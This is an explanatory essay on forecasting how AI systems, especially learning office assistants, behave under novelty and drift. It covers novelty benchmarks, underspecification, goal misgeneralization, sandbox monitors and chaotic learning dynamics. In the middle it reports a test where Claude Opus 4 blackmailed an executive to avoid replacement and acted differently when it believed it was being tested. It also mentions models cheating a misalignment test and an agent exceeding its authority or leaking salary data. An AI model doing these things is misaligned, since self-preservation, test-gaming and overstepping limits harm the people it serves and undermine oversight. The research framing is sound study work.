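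A system can also fail by detecting too many mismatches with its model. Doctor and colleagues describe this happening when developers move planning software for an underwater vehicle from a simple simulator to the sea. Sensor noise makes the vehicle report mismatches constantly, and it can get stuck replanning, freeze or drift off course. The developers had to simplify what the vehicle perceived before it could carry out any worthwhile task.

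Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, also requires the agent to learn. It must pursue its goals, monitor whether events match its expectations, diagnose which part of its knowledge is wrong, and repair that part from limited experience without relearning everything. He proposes plotting performance over time and marking when each change occurs. Performance should drop and then recover, and the plot can be used to measure how long the agent takes to detect the change and how quickly it improves afterwards.

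An average over such a curve can mislead. Suppose a new signature rule raises the office assistant's mistake rate from 1% to 9%, and the excess halves with every 100 tasks as the assistant takes notes on corrections. Over 1,000 tasks, that adds about 12 mistakes to the usual 10, for an average rate of 2.2%. About 7 of the 22 mistakes fall in the first 100 tasks and only 1 in the last 100, so the average understates the mistake rate early on, when staff most need to check the assistant's work, and overstates the rate they can expect later.

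Langley also conjectured that changes affecting everything would do more damage than local ones, but that agents would recover from them faster because every action would provide evidence about the change. If so, the worst case for a forecaster may be a change that affects only one task in fifty, since there are few chances for the assistant to learn from it or for the staff to notice it.

*Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, a 2024 review by Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, argues that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning it gets better at handling adverse events by going through them, as the immune system does. Such a system would be safer to use but harder to predict, because how it handled past novelties would no longer show how it would handle the next one.

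### Monopoly with a hidden change

SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, described by Kejriwal and Thomas, measured how much a novelty changes an agent's results. An agent plays a long series of games against fixed opponents. At some point the evaluators change the game without announcing it and keep the change until the series ends. In a series of 40 games, for example, the first nine might be normal and the rest altered. The agent is not allowed to stop to retrain, and it must signal when it is confident that something has changed. The evaluators compare the share of games it wins before and after the change, and look separately at the last games, when it may have adapted.

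The people who build the agents don't know which changes to expect. If they did, they could write a rule for each one, and the test would measure only how well they had prepared.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports how a board-game agent performed in series of 100 games against three simple opponents. The agent looks one move ahead and estimates how much money each position is worth, using rents, prices and dice probabilities that it updates when it notices a change. The evaluators introduced new classes (such as new types of property or action), new attributes (such as different rents) and new representations (such as a rearranged board), each at three levels of difficulty.

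| Hidden change | Games won, % | Change detected, % | Games won by best rival team's agent, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | – | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 71.1 | 40.0 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 64.9 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 28.9 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 70.5 | 90.3 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 94.4 | 90.0 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 61.5 | 75.0 | 46.2 |
| Representation, easy | 75.0 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
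| Representation, medium | 78.1 | 32.0 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 81.6 | 32.0 | 67.7 |

The agent won less often than usual in six of the nine settings and more often in three. Its average win rate across all nine was 69.6%, about 91% of its normal rate. That average is a poor guide to most of the individual settings, though someone might reasonably call the overall result robust. Only two of the nine results were within 2 points of the average, and a buyer who used it as a prediction would have been 25 points too low in one setting and 41 points too high in another.

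The other obvious ways to predict performance are no more reliable. The labels "easy" and "hard" matched the order of the results for class changes but reversed it for representation changes. Detection rates didn't predict success either, since the agent noticed hard class changes more often than hard representation changes but won far fewer games after them. The ranking of the agents also changed with the setting. The rival was weaker in the normal game and in eight of the nine settings, but it beat Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent by 14 points on hard class changes.

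The detection rates are less precise than their decimal places imply. A rate of 90.3% would result from 28 successes in 31 trials, and with about 30 trials per setting, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The rates also exclude trials with a false alarm before the change. The agent was a hand-built planner for one board game, so none of the percentages applies to a language model.

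Broad categories predict so little because changes in the same category can have very different effects on the game. In normal Monopoly, a player has to own both dark blue properties, Boardwalk and Park Place, before building on either. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that if Boardwalk alone turns lime green, it forms its own set and its owner can build at once, which transforms the game. Turning both properties lime green is a larger change to the same attribute, but it doesn't affect play.

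A new player can change the results as much as a new rule can. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76% of its games against simple opponents. When the evaluators put two copies of it at the same table, the copies won 40.8% and 39.4%. Most of that fall is unavoidable because two equally strong players have to share the wins. Still, a forecaster who knew only the 76% figure would have badly overestimated how often the agent would win at its first table with a strong opponent. This matters for office assistants because they will increasingly deal with each other.

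Research on novelty probably overstates how often novelty does harm, because testers look for harmful changes. Chadwick and colleagues say that a novelty could make the jet's mission easier, but they leave such cases aside. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built a test from the video game Angry Birds that covers all eight levels of the hierarchy, and they designed every task so that the normal solution path would change. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks did much worse on the altered ones. People did far better than any agent and usually adapted faster. These results are good evidence about the ability to adapt, but a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often a change in the real world will require any adaptation.

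### Equal scores and different behaviour

In Monopoly, the evaluators changed the game. Even when nothing has changed, a system's good test record can fail to show how it will behave in a new case, if there were two different ways to pass the tests and the results didn't reveal which one the system used.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random choices made during training. Their accuracies on the standard test were almost identical, between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies had apparently learned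 something about grammar, while others had learned that a sentence tends to follow from another that shares its words, and both kinds scored about equally well on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called the problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data. The researchers found underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. More test data of the same kind doesn't help, because all the models pass. Telling them apart requires a test designed for that purpose, and designing one requires some idea of what the wrong model might have learned.

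The same ambiguity can affect what an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so more of the same training could not have taught the agent which one was intended. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent less likely to miss it.

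This kind of failure is worse for an office than a loss of skill because it is harder to notice. An assistant that can't open a file usually produces an error message. But suppose an assistant has learned to keep the calendar full because full calendars and satisfied staff went together in its training. If someone asks it to protect their time, it will competently book meetings instead.

Unlike the small models in these experiments, language-model agents have read descriptions of almost every goal and rule. But newer models have also had reassuring test scores while behaving differently in other situations, as with the cheating models that passed Wang and colleagues' main misalignment test. In Mao and colleagues' memory tests, GLM-5.1 was safer than MiniMax-M2.7 on OpenClaw but not on Hermes-Agent, so an office that compared the models on only one platform could have picked the worse model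 for the other platform.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a test much closer to the office's case. Sixteen models from several developers controlled a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and it knew of no such case in real use. But a year of well-handled meeting requests would not have helped anyone predict the result. In a variant that prompted the model to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

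The office can use McCoy and colleagues' finding to design a quick check. Before relying on the assistant for a new kind of task, it can give the same few examples of that task to several models that do equally well on the original 2,000 tasks. If their answers differ, results on the original tasks don't determine how a model will handle the new ones, and the office needs to test the assistant on them directly. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text can share the same mistake.

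### How often will a new kind of task turn up?

The office can estimate how often untested kinds of task will arrive, even though it can't know what they will look like. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and Good published it in 1953. It uses the number of kinds of task that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose the office sorts its 2,000 test tasks into kinds and finds 46 kinds with a single task each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task belongs to an unseen kind is

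46 / 2,000 = 2.3%

This is because 46 of the 2,000 tasks are the only ones of their kind in the record. If any one of them were taken out, its kind would not appear among the other 1,999. If the next task comes from the same source as the rest, comparing it with the record is almost the same as comparing a removed task with the other 1,999, so its chance of being a new kind is about 46 in 2,000. Kinds that have appeared many times don't add to this estimate, while a large number of kinds seen only once suggests that many more have not yet been seen.

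The estimate's sampling error also depends on how many kinds of task appeared exactly twice. If 20 kinds did, the standard error is about √(46 + 2 × 20)/2,000, or 0.46 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 3.2%. The office should expect about 23 of its next 1,000 tasks to belong to kinds missing from the tests.

If the test tasks were a random sample of the office's work, the predicted 1% mistake rate needs no added penalty for those 23 tasks, because the 46 single tasks already represent the rare kinds in their proper proportion. The results on those 46 tasks also show how well the assistant handles rare kinds. Suppose 6 of the 20 mistakes fell on them. The mistake rate is then 13% on kinds seen once and 0.7% on everything else, and the office can expect about 3 mistakes among its 23 unfamiliar tasks. The 13% is based on few cases, and its 95% interval runs from about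 5% to 26%. Staff can still use it to decide where to look for mistakes, because 2.3% of the work would account for roughly a third of them.

All this depends on assumptions that the office has to check:

- The future tasks must come from the same source as the test tasks. If a consultant made up the 2,000 tests, 2.3% is the chance that the consultant's next idea would be new.
- Somebody has to fix the definition of a kind beforehand. If every distinct email is its own kind, the next one is almost certain to be new, and if all email is one kind, almost nothing is.
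- The tasks must be roughly independent. Five near-identical requests from one conference would count as a kind seen five times, when they are really a single event.
- The kinds must have stable frequencies. Gradual drift makes the estimate age like any other rate.

Good–Turing applies to rare events that were always possible, such as the once-a-year request to arrange a visa. The first assumption therefore excludes most of the changes SAIL-ON studied. A new signature rule, for example, changes the source of the tasks, and counting past tasks cannot give the probability of such a change.

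### Predicting results from what a task demands

If two tasks look different but make the same demands, success on one should help predict success on the other. Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues built a method on this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a task's demands, such as how much reasoning, specialist knowledge or awareness of one's own limits it requires. A language model applies the rubrics to each question. Some scales rate incidental features that make a question harder or easier, including how atypical it is and how easily a guess could succeed.

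Running an AI system on questions whose demands have been rated shows how its success rate falls as each demand rises. The level at which it succeeds half the time serves as a measure of its ability. A second, much simpler model, called an assessor, learns from those results to predict the system's chance of success on a new question from the question's ratings alone.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with 15 language models and 63 tasks. Their assessors predicted success on individual questions better than predictors based on the question's wording or on a fine-tuned language model. The advantage was largest on tasks and whole benchmarks absent from the assessors' training data. A predictor that relies on wording has little information to use when the wording is new. Microsoft Research, which took part, put the accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o.

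An office should be cautious about the 88% figure, because the benchmarks contain many questions that models get wrong, while an office assistant might make mistakes on only 1% of its tasks. For that assistant, a program that always predicts success would be 99% accurate but useless. The office needs predictions that rank tasks correctly by risk and are calibrated, so that about one in ten tasks with a predicted risk of 10% goes wrong.

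A small example shows how quickly such predictions lose precision outside the tested range. Suppose someone rates the 2,000 test tasks from 1 to 5 for how much planning they need, and none scores above 3. Fitting a logistic curve, in which each extra level multiplies the odds of a mistake by the same factor (here about 3.9), gives these predictions:

| Invented case: planning level | Tasks tested | Mistakes | Predicted mistake rate | 95% interval |
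|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.1–0.7% |
| 2 | 700 | 7 | 1.1% | 0.6–1.7% |
| 3 | 250 | 10 | 3.9% | 2.2–6.9% |
| 4 | 0 | – | 14% | 5–32% |
| 5 | 0 | – | 38% | 10–77% |

The prediction is still useful one level beyond the tests, because even the low end of the interval is well above the assistant's usual 1%. Two levels beyond, we can conclude little more than that the risk is high. The intervals also assume that the curve keeps its shape at untested levels. Fifty tests at level 5 would reduce the uncertainty far more than another 2,000 at level 1, and would cost less.

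Demand ratings describe how hard a task is, so they work better for predicting capabilities than propensities. Moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't make the level harder, so an assessor that considered only difficulty would have predicted success. Similarly, a polite request from a hijacked supplier account demands almost nothing of the assistant's abilities, and the risk depends on what the assistant tends to do with such a request.

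### Unfamiliar games

Newer models have become far better at working out unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the environments. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models when the test launched in March, at 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

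Between spring and autumn, language models went from failing in almost all unfamiliar environments to solving many of them, but for a while this improvement made their results harder to predict. As a simplification, treat each score as the chance of solving a given environment. In March, a forecaster who always predicted failure would have been wrong about once in 200 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the same forecast would have been wrong 30% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra with the standard software, the best blanket forecast is success, and it would be wrong 37% of the time. A system that solves some unfamiliar problems is harder to predict than one that solves none, unless somebody can tell in advance which ones it will solve.

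At 99.9% the outcome becomes easy to predict again, but only for someone who knows which software surrounds the model. The two September scores came from the same model on the same day. They measure only whether it played and how well. Office staff care as much about how an assistant gets a result as about the result itself, including whom it wrote to and which permissions it used, and a nearly perfect score on unfamiliar games doesn't show how it would behave in those respects.

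## Forecasting how a learning system will change

Tests on saved copies show how the office assistant has changed so far. To predict its mistake rate three months ahead, the office also has to forecast what the assistant will learn by then, which depends on the work it gets, how staff react and what it writes in its notes. Ideally, Pacchiardi and colleagues say, someone would test a learning system after every step of learning. Nobody can do that when copies learn constantly and each one learns from different users. They propose instead that developers watch many copies learn before release, then use the records to forecast how copies in use will change. (All numbers for the office are again invented.)

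### Letting many copies learn before release

The proposal combines a sandbox, a closed environment where copies of the system can learn without affecting anyone, with a predictive monitor, a second model that learns from what happened there. It comes down to six steps:

1. Make many copies of the system in its release state.
2. Put each copy through a long series of interactions spread over many sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next.
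3. Give each copy feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or its own reflection, and let it learn in every way it will be able to learn in use.
4. At regular intervals, switch learning off and measure the copy's behavioural profile.
5. Train the monitor to predict the later profile from the present state and the coming interactions, and check it on runs kept out of its training.
6. After release, give the monitor the state of a copy in use and the inputs that copy is likely to receive. It should return a forecast with a margin of error, and warn when the copy is becoming harder to predict or seems to be under attack.

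If b is the behavioural profile, h the number of interactions ahead and M the monitor, the forecast is

b at t+h ≈ M(zₜ, xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₕ)

Longer forecasts are harder partly because the system's answers influence its later inputs, so the monitor has to allow for those too.

A developer can use the same runs to estimate both which profiles the system can reach and where one particular copy is heading. Suppose the developer puts 200 copies of the assistant through three months of simulated office work, and 6 finish with a mistake rate above 3%. Ordinary use therefore leads to a rate that high in about 3% of cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. An office can't tell from this whether its own copy will be one of them. Suppose also that 20 of the copies had saved more than 300 notes after the first month, and 5 of those 20 finished above 3%, compared with 1 of the other 180. An office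 whose assistant has saved 350 notes in its first month should put the risk nearer 25%, though with only 20 such copies the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If the developer chose the 300-note threshold because it separated these copies well, 25% is probably too high, and the developer can estimate by how much from the runs kept back in step 5.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think the map of reachable profiles matters most in ordinary use, while the monitor gives early warning about individual copies. They think the monitor matters more against an attacker, because it may detect a suspicious sequence of inputs. The map then shows how close the dangerous profiles are to everyday ones, and so how much work an attack would take. They would also use the map to ask whether a capability or propensity can grow without limit and, if not, how extreme it could become.

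Some published experiments have carried out parts of the procedure. Al-Tawaha and colleagues replayed streams of messages, froze the agent's memory at intervals and ran fixed probes, but the messages did not change in response to the agent's answers. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent received ratings in response to its answers, and its safety dropped sharply after round 60. Repeating that run with 200 copies would show whether safety drops at about the same point in most copies or never drops in most of them.

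### Objections to the proposal

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several alternative views, including the view that filters on a system's outputs are enough. They expect filters to keep catching clearly harmful outputs, but to miss new capabilities and propensities or detect them too late. That seems right for the office assistant. If it stops asking before it moves meetings, a filter receives only ordinary calendar entries.

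Another view is that developers already explore what a system might do, by fine-tuning it before release or paying people to attack it. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar but reply that current practice ignores specific information about how people will use the system. Developers could add that information to their existing tests, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the work. The larger problem is that deliberately producing a bad behaviour doesn't show how often ordinary use would lead to it.

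A simpler method, from traditional research on online learning, is to rerun all the tests after each learning step. This works when a system learns one well-defined task after another, but a general-purpose assistant that learns separately for every user has too many tasks and too many copies to retest each time.

A more pessimistic view is that nobody can test language-model agents thoroughly even now, because users keep building new agents around the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing these agents requires better methods, and they see their proposal as part of the answer because such agents already learn in context and may also have memory.

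Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system might recognise the sandbox and behave differently there, but they don't discuss cost or how closely simulated users resemble real ones. These may be the more serious difficulties. Testing each of the office's 200 copies on 2,000 tasks, once a month for three months, would take 1.2 million test tasks, on top of the simulated work. And if the simulated staff are more patient than the real ones, the monitor will learn to predict assistants that differ from those in real offices.

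### Predicting a sudden switch in a long session

One predictive monitor of this kind already exists, for learning within a session. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, predict how the examples in a model's context change its answers. They treat each example as evidence for a concept, such as a persona, and describe the result with one equation:

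log odds of answering in line with the concept = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log odds at the start, N is the number of examples so far and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent α sets how quickly further examples lose weight. The last term covers steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. In this term, m is the amount added and a is its effect.

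Without steering, the odds reach even at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). Around that point the behaviour changes fast, although it has changed little before. Suppose that in one long session, staff keep giving the assistant examples of meetings moved without asking. The table shows how likely it is to do the same, for two values of α:

| Invented case: examples so far | 0 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
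| α = 0.4, γ = 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| α = 0.7, γ = 0.93 | 2% | 9% | 14% | 20% | 32% | 50% |

The two assistants are indistinguishable over the first 8 examples, but one reaches even odds after 32 examples and the other after 128.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with five personas that it normally avoids, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a certain thing. The context held up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. When they fitted the equation to part of the data, its predictions for the rest had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and its predicted switch points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. The equation also worked on a different kind of task,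 learning swapped labels for financial sentences.

These numbers are impressive for an equation with four fitted constants, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The held-out data covered new steering strengths rather than later parts of a session, so the equation had already been fitted to long contexts at other strengths. The examples also all pointed the same way, whereas staff give mixed signals. The equation fits averages better than individual answers, and Bigelow and colleagues tested only concepts with two sides and have not yet tried larger models.

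### Predicting from a single answer

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* trains a forecaster with supervised learning, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend for monitors, but the system it predicts stays fixed. The forecaster starts as a copy of the reasoning model it predicts. It reads the question, reasoning and answer from one run and predicts how likely the model is to give the same answer again. A separate version predicts how much removing part of the question would change the answer. To create the training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version.

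On Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's ranking of answers by repeatability had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ranking, compared with 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6 when given the same runs. On the effect of removing text, the forecaster scored 0.65, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6. It used less than one ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power.

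Forecasting skill carried over poorly to new questions. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, forecasters trained on two sets of questions scored between 0.005 and 0.24 for repeatability on a third. After up to about 600 steps of extra training on the third set, they scored between 0.19 and 0.54. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* doesn't test what happens when the model itself changes. A forecaster for the office assistant would have learned how the release version reasons, so its predictions could become less reliable with each month of notes. The office would need to check them against new runs of the assistant.

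### Predicting the effects of training data

A developer about to train a model can examine the data first. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed one way to do this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They take a model's average internal activity when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and subtract the average when it doesn't, which gives a direction in the model's activity. They then measure how much further the training answers lie along that direction than the model's own answers to the same questions. In their experiments, a larger gap before training correlated with a larger shift in the trait afterwards.

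This kind of forecast covers only the traits that somebody thought to look for. A developer might check for sycophancy, but probably would not have built a vector for goblins before ChatGPT started mentioning them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a more open-ended method, in which a language model reads a dataset and lists the changes that training on it would probably cause, even on unrelated questions. The model is told to make each prediction specific enough to test and to base it on a particular feature of the data. The list may include changes that never appear and miss changes that do, so a fair score has to count both kinds of error.

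*From Data to Behavior* (2026) is also about predicting unintended behaviour before training. The narrower *TuneAhead* (2026) uses dataset statistics and short trial runs to predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning. It comes with a warning against using it as a safety filter, because it doesn't assess safety or factual accuracy.

All these methods need the training data. If the office assistant's developer trains on users' reactions, next month's data doesn't exist yet, so a forecast for next month would also have to predict those reactions. The methods are better suited to checking each batch of data just before an update. In a process like Cursor's, that would give a few hours' warning.

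### Small differences that grow

A monitor can learn from earlier runs only if similar states lead to similar results. In a chaotic system they do so only for a while, because two almost identical states move apart exponentially:

gap after t steps ≈ starting gap × e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast two trajectories that start close together separate. The gap between them doubles every (ln 2)/λ steps. Weather forecasters, for example, know the equations well but can't measure today's atmosphere precisely enough to predict next month's weather.

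Suppose that errors in a forecast of the assistant's mistake rate double every 100 tasks, and that the office can accept an error of up to 1 percentage point. A test on 2,000 tasks measures today's rate with a standard error of about 0.22 points. This error reaches 1 point after 2.2 doublings, so the forecast lasts about 220 tasks. A test on 200,000 tasks cuts the starting error to 0.022 points, and the forecast lasts about 550 tasks, a gain of 330 tasks for a hundred times as much testing. Under the steady drift assumed earlier, 0.1 points per 1,000 tasks, a forecast based on even the smaller test would stay within 1 point for almost 8,000 tasks.

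A developer can copy the exact state of a software system, which is impossible with the weather. But nobody knows the exact wording of next week's emails, and random word choices soon make even exact copies differ. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that randomness doesn't prevent chaos, since random systems can also amplify small differences. They consider chaos plausible in all three kinds of learning but report no measurements of it, so the doubling time of 100 tasks is only an illustration.

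### Habits the sandbox never showed

A forecast can also fail when every copy in the sandbox settles into one pattern of behaviour but the copy in use settles into another. An attractor is a set of states that a system tends to end up in, and its basin is the set of starting states that lead there. A Hopfield network, an early type of neural network, stores several patterns as attractors, and watching it settle into one gives no information about the others.

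An assistant's notes could work in a similar way. If the assistant asks before moving a meeting and gets a quick reply, it may save a note that asking works, and ask more often. If a busy manager tells it to stop asking, it may note that and ask less often, which leaves it fewer chances to learn that some people like to be asked. User feedback can strengthen either habit. If the simulated staff in the sandbox are patient, all 200 copies might end up asking, and the developer would have no sign that the other habit could develop.

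One example is enough to establish either problem. To look for chaos, a tester could run two copies with the same random choices, change one word in an email that one of them receives, and measure whether their behaviour diverges exponentially. A single copy settling somewhere new would show that there is a second attractor. But no number of well-behaved runs can rule out either problem, because the system could still reach states it never visited in the sandbox.

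If the tester tries 200 pairs and none diverges, the rule of three puts the share of diverging pairs below 1.5%, with about 95% confidence. This limit holds only for pairs chosen in the same way as the tested ones. It may be good enough for everyday office work if the simulated work was realistic. It offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the exceptions, and the behaviour an attack causes may last long after the attack has ended.

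Chaos and multiple attractors can each occur without the other. For the office, chaos would mean forecasting over shorter periods, while several attractors would mean trying a wider range of simulated staff. Pacchiardi and colleagues say it is possible that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both problems, but that nobody has the evidence to tell, and that trajectory tests on today's systems would supply it. Developers may also be able to choose learning methods that make a system easier to forecast.

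### When two learners try to predict each other

Forecasting is even harder when the system reacts to the forecaster. Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning method they use.

Foster and Young's main example is matching pennies. Players A and B each show one side of a coin. A wins if the sides match, and B wins if they differ. When the prize is a dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, and each can correctly predict that the other will do so. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks and drinks that vary by outcome, so that neither player knows how much the other values each prize.

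Suppose A predicts that B will show tails, and so shows tails too. If B is good at predicting, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Two confident predictions can't both be right, so if both players predict well, at least one must be choosing at random. But a rational player does that only when both options are worth exactly the same. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 12.7%, B's values for the four prizes would have to balance exactly at 12.7%. Since those values could be any numbers within a range, the chance of an exact balance is zero. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly. The full proof also covers players who plan ahead, and shows that at least one player's average error never shrinks to zero.

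Despite this result, an outsider watching the game may see regularities, such as an overall share of heads that becomes stable. Kalai and Lehrer had also shown earlier that players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Critics argue that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies.

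Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied players who are much less clever. In their version of rock–paper–scissors, both players gradually use a move more often if it does better than their average. The rule for the first player's move i is

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

where xᵢ is the share of turns on which the player uses that move. The second player follows the same rule. When a tie is worth nothing to either player, the paths are regular. When one player gains slightly from a tie and the other loses the same amount, some paths become chaotic.

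When a tie was worth 0.25 points, a first player who started by choosing paper 1%, 2% or 3% of the time followed a chaotic path. At 4% or 5%, the path was regular. When a tie was worth 0.5 points, the largest Lyapunov exponent was about 0.062, so small errors doubled roughly every 11 units of the model's time. On all paths, including chaotic ones, the players' long-run average payoff was the same as if they had chosen the three moves at random with equal odds, so the average remained predictable.

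Staff and an office assistant share few of these conditions:

| Condition | Foster and Young | Sato and colleagues | Staff and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | Opposed | Opposed | Mostly shared |
| How they choose | Best action, given their predictions | Small steps towards moves that do well | Neither, exactly |
| Evidence about the other side | Past actions only | Results of their own moves | Actions, notes, tests on copies |
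| Length of play | Endless | Endless | Months or years |

The interests matter most, because if a manager predicts that the assistant will book the larger room, the assistant gains nothing by booking the smaller one instead. The office can also read the assistant's notes and test a frozen copy of it, which players in a game cannot do to each other. So neither result shows that the office's forecasts must fail.

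The results are more relevant when the assistant bargains over prices with a supplier's agent, or when a monitor faces an attacker who learns what the monitor catches, because a correct prediction then gives the other side a reason to change. The assumptions still don't fit exactly, since real agents are neither perfectly rational nor limited to tiny steps. But *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, a follow-up, also found cycles and chaos among learners that gradually forget past experience, so chaos doesn't depend on the tidy rules of the original game.

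Shared interests don't make everything predictable either. Suppose meetings can be handled well in two ways: the assistant asks first while staff watch for its questions, or it books at once while staff check afterwards. Each works only if both sides follow it. Under the learning rule above, with equal payoffs for the two arrangements, both sides settle on asking if the assistant's starting rate of asking and the staff's starting rate of watching add up to more than 100%. If they add up to less, both settle on booking at once. For example, if the assistant asks 60% of the time, they settle on asking when staff watch 45% of the time, but on booking at once when staff watch 35% of the time. Behaviour changes smoothly, without chaos, but in this example a forecaster who misjudged the staff's starting rate by ten points would predict the wrong outcome.

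### New beliefs and what an agent pursues

Forecasts so far have measured changes in behaviour by mistakes or traits. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can also change what an agent in effect pursues, even if nobody changes its goals. An agent has to decide what its goals mean in practice, and new beliefs can change that. If it concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, a rule about being honest and harmless to people will lead it to act differently. Herd compares this with a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out where meat comes from.

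In the office, the assistant might have a rule to share salary bands only with staff. After months of seeing contractors at team meetings, it saves a note that contractors count as staff. It then sends them the salary bands, still following the rule but with a broader definition of staff.

Herd expects developers to build agents with this kind of memory because it is useful. He compares an agent without it to an office worker who can't form new memories and can only do simple tasks by looking up instructions. Even data entry goes better when people learn to recognise common errors. He also thinks developers will struggle to block the harmful beliefs while keeping the useful ones, since a note about where to file reports and a note about who counts as a person are both things the agent has learned. Over time, an agent that reflects on its conclusions might settle on a stable set of values.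 Herd doesn't know whether those values would depend on the path the agent took or could be predicted from its starting state, which is the question of multiple attractors again.

His evidence was thin in April 2025. He cited reports of chatbots claiming to be self-aware and of models drifting into radical statements in long conversations with each other, but said he had neither studied the reports deeply nor reproduced them. He also knew of no agent that managed its own long-term memory in the way he described. Agents like those Mao and colleagues tested now do this, saving claims and relying on them later. Those tests show that a note can alter an agent's advice, but they don't show an agent reasoning its way to a new understanding of its goals.

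Several replies weaken the argument. In the comments on Herd's post, the writer Gwern Branwen observed that ChatGPT's memory at the time seemed to retrieve a few snippets and a summary of the user. It either had a fact from another session or it didn't, and he saw little effect on its usefulness. A memory like that is less likely to reshape an agent's values than one that lets the agent build on its own conclusions. Another reply is that the underlying language model still does the reasoning, so training it well should still help. Herd agrees. He rejected a commenter's claim that most current safety work will fail on future systems, and thinks the work is useful but probably leaves a gap. He also accepts that most of what an agent learns will only help it pursue the same goals more effectively.

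Written notes are also easier to inspect than weights. The office could search them for anything that redefines a group of people or a permission. But it could miss a change that comes from combining several notes that are each harmless, as happened when an agent combined two severance payments into a promise it had no authority to make.

Herd suggests testing his idea now, in simple text-based worlds where an agent doesn't need to be very capable. The office could run a similar test by asking copies of the system, with and without the new notes, who counts as staff and what needs approval. Its usual probes check only for a wrong recipient, time or folder, and may not include a case with a contractor, so they might miss the problem.

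## Detecting that a prediction no longer holds

Any forecast of how the office assistant will change can turn out wrong, so the office needs a way to notice when its predicted 1% mistake rate no longer applies. It has to choose what to watch, how often to look and what to compare the results with. (All numbers for the office are again invented.)

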